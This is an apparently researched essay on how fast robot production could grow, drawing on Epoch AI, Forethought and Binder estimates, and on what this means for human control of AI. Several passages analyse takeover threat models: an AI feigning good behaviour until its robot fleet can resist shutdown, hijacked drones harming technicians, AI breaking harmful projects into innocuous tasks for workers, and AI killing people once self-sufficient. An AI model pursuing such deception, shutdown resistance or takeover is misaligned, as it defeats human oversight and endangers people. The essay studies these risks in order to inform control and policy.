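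The argument depends on who would suffer from the fault. If it would mainly injure a country's own workers or wreck its own factories, the government has good reason to pause whatever its rival does. The dilemma is real when pausing would certainly hurt the country that pauses, while the danger is uncertain or shared by the whole world, as it would be if an AI escaped control. The length of the pause matters too, since few customers would change supplier over a two-day halt to install an update.

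The argument is weak for humanoids today because they produce so little. It is stronger for ordinary industrial robots. China made 794,781 of them in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier. Many of these robots follow fixed programs, so they would not need to stop because of a fault in an advanced AI model, but that would change if MIIT succeeds in putting agents inside them.

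Governments sometimes accept economic losses for security, but the American and Chinese examples are poor evidence that either government would pause its own factories over a fault in AI. The United States has cut itself off from new models made by the world's dominant suppliers. China's export controls could hurt Unitree, which earns 40% of its revenue abroad, according to Citi analysts. Both governments acted to protect themselves from a rival, and neither restricted its own makers' robots at home.

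One advantage of the rivalry for control is that it keeps the two countries' robot fleets separate, so a fault or hijacking in one need not spread to the other. This protection would largely disappear if makers in both countries built on the same open model. Within China, MIIT hopes to cultivate two or three "ecosystem-dominating" AI companies, which could leave many factories relying on the same software. However, separate fleets also mean that Washington could not simply switch off Chinese robots if Beijing lost control of them.

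A stronger reply to the competition argument is that governments have considerable power over physical industry, which is slow to build and hard to hide. The Chinese government can refuse export licences and set the terms on which companies enter the market. It also owns State Grid, which buys robots and supplies most of the country's electricity. An AI trying to get more robots would have to get around these powers or persuade officials to help it.

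These powers work only if leaders choose to use them. China's humanoid output has grown rapidly since the NDRC's first warning in November 2025. That warning was about waste rather than danger, and the government never ordered the makers to stop, so the growth does not show that it would fail to halt them in an emergency. But the government clearly wants the industry to expand. According to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides*, the guidelines of 9 October that criticised blind investment also called for wider use of AI in humanoid robots.

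A joint pause would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, provided each side could check that the other had stopped. Checking would be easier for robots than for software, because inspectors can visit a factory and see whether its machines are idle. They would find it much harder to establish which AI model a working robot was running.

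## Epoch AI's estimate of how fast robot production could grow

How soon robots could weaken control over AI depends partly on how quickly factories can make them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how far production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted almost unlimited numbers. For humanoids, they think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible within three years of such a leap. That would take about 10 to 20 very large factories, tens of thousands of workers and a much larger supply of a few specialised parts, so governments could intervene at several points.

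### Output of the five main types

In the authors' figures, the doubling time is the time in which yearly production doubles.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
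| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

About 99% of these machines are wheeled robots or drones, and most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms are used mainly in car and electronics factories. Their market is old and grows slowly, although China's industrial expansion sped it up in the 2010s. Quadrupeds are newer, and companies buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have cut the price of a basic one to about $1,600.

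Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Research and publicity purchases also dominate the market, and they are a poor guide to demand for robots that work. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research, education and data collection still accounted for more than 60% of shipments, and manufacturing and warehousing together for 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026).

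Epoch AI still treats the trend as some evidence. Robot makers have had little reason so far to invest in highly automated production lines, and such investment could sustain growth if humanoids became useful.

### Extending the trends to 2031

Epoch AI calculates that if every trend continued to 2031, there would be about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These appear to be running totals rather than one year's output, because drone production that doubled every 33 months would reach only about 73 million a year in 2031, while all the drones made up to then would add up to roughly 300 million. Epoch AI considers the projections for quadrupeds, drones and wheeled robots plausible if pilot projects in delivery, logistics and surveillance succeed, but the one for humanoids much more speculative.

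The estimate for humanoid robots depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16,000 in 2025, production can double twelve times by 2031 if each doubling takes six months, but only eight times if each takes nine months.

| Doubling time | Humanoids made in 2031 | Total made, 2025–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 65.5 million | 87 million |
| 9 months | 4.1 million | 6.8 million |
| 12 months | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |

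The figure of 87 million is somewhat higher than Epoch AI's 75 million, presumably because Epoch AI used an unrounded doubling time. Making each doubling take three months longer cuts production in 2031 by 94%.

Shipments in 2026 suggest a doubling time between six and nine months. A six-month doubling time would give 64,000 humanoids for the year, and a nine-month one about 40,000. Makers shipped more than 38,000 from January to September, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If they ship another 16,000 in the fourth quarter, the year's total will be about 54,000, implying a doubling time of about seven months. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expected more than 50,000. The Chinese ministry's much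 higher count would imply faster growth, but it can't be fairly compared with Epoch's starting point.

Market analysts expect growth to slow. The research firm IDC raised its 2030 forecast by about half, to more than 750,000 humanoids, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026). Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million (Fortune, 2026). Reaching these figures from 16,000 in 2025 would mean doubling every ten or eleven months.

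### How production grew in wartime

To estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which war forced factories to make much more of a product. They compared the factor by which output multiplied each year before the shock with the factor after it. The last column below divides the second factor by the first.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
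|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI puts the acceleration in the most comparable cases at a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production now grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. That acceleration would raise the annual factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double roughly every five to seven months (Epoch AI gives five to eight). Production of arms, wheeled robots and drones is growing more slowly, and Epoch AI estimates that it would double every 10 to 16 months.

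For humanoids, Epoch AI imagines that the leap comes at the end of 2027. It assumes that by then growth will have slowed to a doubling about every nine months, with production at about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime acceleration would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The comparison could understate or overstate how fast robot production would grow. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than anything in the table, so companies would spend more to remove bottlenecks. But wartime growth relied partly on governments, which could order car factories to make tanks, and output fell sharply once they stopped buying. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

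### Factories and workers

Installing and testing the equipment in a new robot factory is a bigger job than constructing the building. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière therefore think a Chinese robot factory could open in 6 to 9 months with unlimited funding, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker, taking 6 to 10 months in the United States. Ford converted a very large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, and Tesla also chose conversion for its first Optimus lines at Fremont.

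Epoch AI bases its estimate of the number of factories needed on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American humanoid maker Agility. The plant has 70,000 square feet of floor space and currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility is aiming for 10,000. Epoch AI assumes the plant reaches 60% of that target, which would mean about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 cars per square foot. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

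Building those plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The second estimate may be far too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of plants would need nearly 800,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number but expects larger plants to need fewer people per robot. None of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

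### The parts that would run out first

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers. A reducer is a set of gears between an electric motor and a joint that converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

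Denain and Rivière divide the world's annual production of each type of reducer by the number in a fairly simple humanoid. Such a humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and factories make about 3 million a year. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and factories make about 2 million a year. Either supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 total. The real limit is lower because quadrupeds and factory robots also use these reducers.

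Tesla's target of a million Optimus robots a year is twice this limit, and its long-term target is twenty times the limit. Optimus may also need more reducers than the robot in the calculation. Epoch AI counts roughly 50 actuators (motorised units that produce movement) in each hand, and if much of the industry adopted hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. To meet its targets, Tesla would have to build more reducer capacity than any company has today.

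A third type, the strain wave gear or harmonic reducer, may be scarcer than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI puts world production at about 12 million a year, enough for a million humanoids. But the estimate that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million of these gears, six times world production, implies that factories make only about 2.3 million a year. If that is right, and each humanoid needs 12, there are enough gears for fewer than 200,000 humanoids a year. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites an estimate that 1.4 million were shipped for robots in China in 2025, which fits the lower figure better but covers only one country and one use.

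Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production, because reducers need precision measured in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. On current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A doubling would allow a million humanoids a year, so Tesla alone could use all the world's reducers in 2028 if it met its target. If demand leapt, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. There are signs that suppliers can expand that fast. Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expected to ship more than a million in 2026.

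Other shortages would follow. Current supplies of torque sensors and of the high-resolution encoders that track a joint's position would each support 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the current supply of servo motors would support about 4.5 million.

### Three years after a leap

Considering factories and parts together gives lower numbers than the wartime comparison. If the leap came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands. Quadrupeds, which are easier to make, could reach 8 to 15 million a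 year, and drones could reach 100 to 200 million.

The leap this scenario assumes has not happened. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), Rivière and Denain warn that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may go badly in real use. IT之家 reports that humanoids in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that clearer growth is expected there in the first half of 2027.

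### Where governments could intervene

If Epoch AI is right about the time needed to build factories, a government that waited until robots could clearly do most manual work would have about a year before production rose much. It could use that year to refuse building permits or electricity connections, or to require new plants to have a working system for stopping the robots. There would be less time in China, where a factory can open in six to nine months. Converted car plants would also be harder to spot than new factories, because most of the change happens indoors.

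The workers could also slow production by striking or by reporting what they see. Their power would be limited because most of the jobs need no advanced skills and employers could train replacements during construction.

Reducers are probably the best point of control, because nobody can make humanoids of current design without them. China's government is best placed to use it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect Chinese makers to ship 67% of the world's high-precision reducers by the end of 2030, though only 11 people had answered the question. It was posed by the user exmateriae and is one of a series linked to Epoch's work. The Chinese government has used a similar advantage before, winning major concessions by restricting exports of rare earths, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*.

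The US government has less power over the supply of robots. The FCC could go beyond its July ban and revoke the approval of existing foreign models. That would reduce sales in the United States, but Chinese factories could keep producing for other countries. The ban also exempts fixed robots such as industrial arms, according to SoylentNews (2026), so American companies can still use foreign machines to build robots.

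None of these measures would stop robots already at work, but if a government also cut off spare parts, the fleet could shrink as joints wore out.

Governments may prefer to speed up robot production. They drove the wartime surges in the table, and robots that could do most manual work could bring economic growth and military strength. On Metaculus, 21 forecasters gave a 60% chance that some state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. A government paying for such a project would be reluctant to delay production, but it could attach safety conditions to the money.

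### Drones, and robots that build robots

Controlling factories would do much less to limit drones. During the war in Ukraine, production of camera-guided drones started in small workshops, without traditional factories, and rose to more than 2 million a year. A government could monitor 20 giant plants far more easily than thousands of workshops. Many millions of drones and wheeled robots also already exist. Neither drones nor robot vacuum cleaners could replace the workers who keep AI running. A robot vacuum cleaner would also be of little use to an AI resisting shutdown, but a hijacked drone could injure the technician sent to cut the power.

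Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, rather than a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Such an AI would still have to wait for concrete to set, but it might design robots that need fewer scarce parts. Better software has already had a similar effect on a small scale. The American company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers instead of complex hands.

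Epoch AI's estimate also mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which Epoch AI expects to matter only after the first few waves of production. This omission is hard to justify for long, because the scenario begins with robots that can do most manual work, and such robots could presumably work in a robot factory. At 200,000 humanoids a year, one year's output would exceed the higher estimate of factory staff, which is 120,000 people. Robot labor might change little in the first year, because the delay comes from building and testing production lines rather than from a lack of workers. After that, robots could speed up both construction and the supply of parts.

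Forecasters on Metaculus expect commercial robots to be able to assemble a personal computer on their own in early 2030, and general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house in 2032. If they are right, people will do most of the work of making robots until about the end of the period Epoch AI's estimate covers. Once robots could take over that work, production would grow faster and human workers would lose their power to slow it.

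## Forethought's model of robots that build robots

Once robots can do the work in robot factories, they can build more factories, which make more robots. The growth that would follow is the subject of *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. They estimate that the number of robots could double about once a year at first, and eventually every few days or weeks. Growth that fast would leave people less and less time to find and correct faults. They also expect AI to direct human workers for a while before robots can replace them, and this period matters for control because people can refuse an instruction.

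Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They assume that AI has already automated most intellectual work, including AI research. They expect this to happen before physical work is automated because digital tasks have more training data and fewer practical obstacles. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as its training ends, whereas a million robots take years to build.

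### People directed by AI

The first of the paper's three stages, AI-directed human labour, needs no robots. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch and advise them as they worked. It could talk a novice through wiring a fuse box, use the recordings to improve a whole factory's methods, and coordinate thousands of people on one building project. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

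| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old work |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to ten. The last factor is a guess, and it is hard to believe for the world as a whole, because far more people already do manual work than office work. Without it, the gain is sixfold. The other two factors may also overlap, since some firms are more productive because they employ better workers. But the first factor assumes that performance follows a normal distribution, and if a few workers are far better than the rest, copying their methods would achieve more.

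Even a threefold gain would give employers a strong reason to adopt such a system, and they could do so quickly because it needs little new hardware. AI would then be able to act in the physical world through human workers before it had robots. Unlike the OpenAI agents of July 2026, an AI that directed a building's maintenance staff could tell someone to lock the server room.

The person could refuse, ask a colleague what the instruction was for, or call the police. But an AI could divide a harmful project into harmless-looking jobs, so that a welder making a bracket would not know what it was part of. Workers who have followed good advice for years may also stop questioning it. Firms could strengthen this check by telling workers the purpose of each job and protecting those who refuse.

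An AI that directs people would also be hard to switch off without losing output. If output really had risen tenfold, a shutdown could cut it by up to 90%, at least until managers took over again. Correcting the AI would be easier than shutting it down, since the same workers could follow a different model's instructions the next day.

This stage might not last long. The recordings of people at work would be good training data for robots, including Tesla's Optimus.

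### How long the first doubling would take

In the second stage, autonomous factories replace human manual workers. Some machines would make parts for others across many factories, and together they could reproduce the whole system, though no single robot would copy itself. Many robots would be humanoids at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but other designs would gradually take over. Davidson and Hadshar define the robot doubling time as how long the number of robots and similar machines in the world takes to double, whereas Epoch AI measures yearly production. The most recent doubling took six years.

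Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time under full automation in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year could pay for a second factory in one year. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper has billions, evidently a slip). Dividing the capital by the value produced in a year gives about two years. AI could run the factories better, which might cut the time by a factor of two to four, and robots could work at night. However, complex factories often take more than a year to build. The paper's estimate is roughly a year or less.

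The simple division leaves out compounding. If every new machine went to work as soon as it was finished, the same figures would give a doubling time of 1.4 years instead of two. The division also leaves out the output needed to replace worn-out machines, and including it would lengthen the doubling time.

The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

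Davidson and Hadshar do not believe the number of robots could double in five months, because that would require building new factories in weeks. The price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, since the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. After accounting for this, they estimate a doubling time of one to two years, which they shorten to about a year because AI would replace expensive human engineers. They give this method less weight.

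A first doubling time of exactly one year is more precise than the evidence allows. The suggested time is "on the order of a year" in the main text, but "a few years, rather than months or decades" in the appendix's conclusion. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data and reaches a similar figure, with output doubling roughly every year. Damon Binder works for the funder Coefficient Giving and wrote the essay for the online publication AI Frontiers. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, adds the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out, and replaces human workers with robots and computer chips. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John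 von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. The full calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), includes a pessimistic case in which output doubles in just over two years even though robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories run no more intensively than they do now.

The US economy grows far more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Robots would remove the staffing limit and make it worthwhile to reinvest much more of what the economy produces.

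The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their factory method, and both estimates assume full automation and rely on American data. But Binder's calculation includes the mines, power plants and construction firms that a factory-only ratio leaves out.

A one-year doubling time also describes an economy that has already reorganised around making machines. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two to double again. Robot production could reach tens of millions within a few years, broadly in line with Epoch AI's more optimistic cases. Governments would therefore have some years of warning before growth reached full speed.

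### Why later doublings would be shorter

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. An experience curve shows how many times production must double before the cost halves. If robots cost half as much to make, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time, so the growth rate doubles.

The cost halves after about 3 doublings of production across the whole economy. Hardware industries need 1 to 2.5 doublings, and some energy and chemical industries need up to 10. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at 1 doubling but has not published its data. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between 1 and 5 times before its growth rate doubles.

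Suppose the world has 10 million capable robots and the first doubling takes a year. After ten doublings there would be just over 10 billion, more than one for every person alive. At a constant pace this would take ten years. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the one before, the growth rate doubles after about three doublings, as the economy-wide experience curve implies. The ten doublings then take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ years, or about 4.5 years.

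| Doubling | Robots at the end | Time this doubling takes | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 million | 12 months | 1.0 |
| 4th | 160 million | 6.1 months | 3.0 |
| 7th | 1.3 billion | 3.1 months | 4.0 |
| 10th | 10.2 billion | 1.6 months | 4.5 |

If the pattern never stopped, the number of robots would become infinite after five years, so something must slow the growth before then. The illustration is most useful for the middle years.

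Suppose robot makers need six months to notice a fault in new robots, trace its cause and test a repair. If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows by 41% in that time, so about 29% of all robots have the fault when the repair is ready. In the last six months of the accelerating case, the number grows nearly eightfold, so about 87% of all robots have it.

How much this matters depends on the fault. An update could fix a software fault in every connected robot, but a weak joint would have to be repaired in each one, probably by other robots with the same flaw. Larger numbers also make rare faults easier to notice. A fault that injures someone once in a million robot-years would cause about ten injuries a year among 10 million robots, but 10,000 among 10 billion. AI could shorten the six months by doing much of the testing, though people would then rely on one AI to check another.

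If an AI deliberately behaved well until it had enough robots to resist shutdown, a large fleet would not reveal its intentions. Faster growth would let the AI reach that point sooner and leave people less time to act on a first suspicion. Davidson and Hadshar similarly argue that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many of the ways it could do so depend on its controlling new physical infrastructure.

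Binder's later work supports the idea that growth would speed up, but less than in the illustration. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling once producers adapt their methods, for example by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

### Very small machines and the speed of living things

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see build things from molecules or atoms. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones because they have more surface for their volume, so they can take in material faster relative to their weight. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than animals. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. Unlike robots, such machines would be too small for inspectors to count or fence in.

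Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how quickly a robot population could double at most. A fruit fly matures in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling in a little over a day on average. Rats can double in about six weeks. The paper treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a limit for robots.

A superintelligence might design something that beats this limit, since evolution did not select purely for fast reproduction. Fruit flies have brains and reproduce in days, but an industrial system might not be able to match that speed. A fly eats food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot economy has to mine and refine its materials and generate its own power. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that fruit flies might be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy.

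The paper's other calculation gives even less support. It extends the experience curves to 100 trillion humanoids, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. The doubling time is then a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall. The last result is absurd, which shows that the curves are a poor guide to production a billion times larger than today's. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed weekly doublings again in a January 2026 podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* The case for them remains much more speculative than the case for a first doubling within a few years.

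### Materials, energy and chips

A common objection is that the raw materials would run out. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining methods. This is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because those past economies grew by only a few per cent a year.

Binder's reply is stronger because he estimates the slowdown. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. He expects that over the first several doublings, miners of copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output. In his main case, this would add roughly a week to a doubling time of about ten and a half months.

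Energy is a more serious limit. Building enough factories and machines for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, according to Part 1. Coal would last, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. At today's costs, an economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. No economy can keep growing faster than its power plants can produce enough energy to replace themselves. A government that wanted to slow the growth would therefore achieve more by refusing permits for power plants than by restricting mines.

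Advanced chips might be another bottleneck. A reader of Part 1 argued that chip production is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to make, that extra money might not expand it fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, but said he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector. If the reader is right, the few companies and governments that control chip production could slow the whole process.

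### Regulation and the race between states

Governments could also forbid or limit the growth. Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and a ban in one place would move the factories elsewhere. Even if China and the United States both agreed to stop, he argues, they would have to prevent every other country from acquiring the robots and the AI. In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a Forethought podcast about his work, Binder again discusses why competition would make restraint unstable.

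Binder's argument is weaker if the technology depends on a few suppliers. A small country that welcomed robot factories would still need chips, machine tools and reducers from abroad, and the exporting countries could refuse to sell them. Binder also calls a few years' delay in adopting AI "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI (AI that can do the work people do) will arrive. A delay that short may be negligible when forecasting growth over decades, but it could matter a great deal for control, because in the accelerating case above the number of robots grows from 10 million to 10 billion in only four and a half years.

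Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might industrialise faster, and even win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI. One possible reason is that an authoritarian government can hold down consumption and put more output into new factories. In Binder's calculations, an economy that reinvests everything doubles every year, while one that reinvests half doubles every 20 months. After five years, the first would be 32 times its original size and the second eight times. Binder expects competition to push most countries and companies towards high reinvestment, which would narrow the gap in growth rates.

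The historical support for the claim is limited. In Epoch AI's wartime cases, American production of tanks and fighter planes accelerated more than Soviet tank production. Authoritarian governments can also waste what they invest, and China's planners have warned of a glut of similar humanoids. Forethought still takes the possibility seriously. An episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* in March 2026 discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI. In November, according to Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

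An authoritarian lead could weaken control in democracies too, because a government that feared being outproduced in weapons would be tempted to skip safety inspections. In the authoritarian state itself, a leader could order every factory to halt without approval from a court or parliament, but officials might be afraid to report the fault that made a halt necessary.

### If AI cannot do all the intellectual work

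All these growth rates assume AI that can do nearly everything a human worker can, and the calculations provide no evidence that such AI is coming. Binder writes that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues in Part 1 that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that they may be right, but calls that prediction "a claim about technology rather than economics".

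Partial automation could still produce a great deal of growth. If people had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one, provided they could learn it. If that task were repairing chip-making equipment, training would take years and growth would stall much earlier. The people who did it could also halt the system by refusing to work, however many robots it had.

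AI and robots may also arrive in a different order from the one Davidson and Hadshar expect. Tesla and the Chinese makers are building humanoids before any AI can use them for general work. If millions of them are already in factories and warehouses when such an AI appears, it could start using them after a software update. The slow early doublings would then be over, and people would have lost the years of warning they would have provided.

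## The debate over when AI could survive without human workers

If machines could do every job that keeps AI running, people could no longer stop AI by refusing to work. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Much of their disagreement is about robots, especially how well robot hands work and how often robots break. The timing matters for control because an AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, although this dependence gives people less power over it than one might expect.

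### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra set out the idea in her post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026) because she found the term AGI too vague to forecast. She counts AI as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that were left.

The most urgent job would be to keep the existing machines running. Robots would have to repair power stations, transmission lines and data centres, and eventually replace them all. Cotra suggests that AI could at first fit more copies of itself on the same chips by distilling itself into smaller models or writing more efficient code. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power plants. To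 keep growing after that, AI would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Whether AI could survive without human workers depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on what the AI can do, so even extremely capable AI could still need people. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but the electricity company still employs people and has bought no robots. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed.

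Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt full automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible, because the industry is lightly regulated and likes new technology. If suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over their work. Adoption this fast is plausible for AI developers and chip designers, but less so for mines and power stations, where permits can take years and governments already inspect the work.

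### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

It may be hard to tell when AI has become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds that a sector would cross on the way to full automation.

| Threshold | What happens to output if people stop working | Cotra's guess for AI research |
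|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | It falls drastically, but not to zero | Within a couple of years, or possibly already |
| Parity | It falls less than it would without the AI | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | It rises | Within a year of parity |

Tractors and combine harvesters raise yields enormously, but farming has not reached adequacy because these machines would stand idle without people. Chess is past supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a computer down.

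Cotra applies the thresholds to both AI research, which makes models better, and the whole AI production stack. If agents replaced every AI researcher today, she thinks they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she would not be shocked if they could already keep research going with difficulty. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* addresses full automation of AI research and development, a much higher threshold than adequacy, and puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%, up from about 15%.

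She gives no dates for AI production in the text of her post, but expects it to follow research. AI systems that had taken over their own research could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots or running a mine, from far less data than today's systems need. Adequacy in production would then depend mainly on building and installing enough machines. She writes that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on an automated military and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

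Adequacy in production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency. If chip factories lost 10% of their machines a year and robots could replace only half of those, the factories would still make chips without people, but they would slowly lose capacity. The thresholds also affect human control differently. A strike would no longer halt AI production completely after adequacy. Employers would have a reason to dismiss their staff once AI reached supremacy, and people whose labour nobody needs may lose economic influence as well.

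### Human labour as a check on AI

The argument that robots would weaken control by replacing workers goes like this:

1. An AI that depends on human labour will stop working if it kills its workers or they leave.
2. Such an AI therefore has a reason not to attack people, and people can stop it by refusing to work.
3. Robots that could do all the work would end this dependence.
4. Robots would therefore remove a check on AI.

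Cotra argues, and it is hard to dispute, that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself. But that risk would deter the AI only if it recognised it and cared. It might have a goal it could reach before the power failed, or it might overestimate what its robots could do. If human experts can't tell whether a few thousand remaining workers are replaceable, an AI could get it wrong too.

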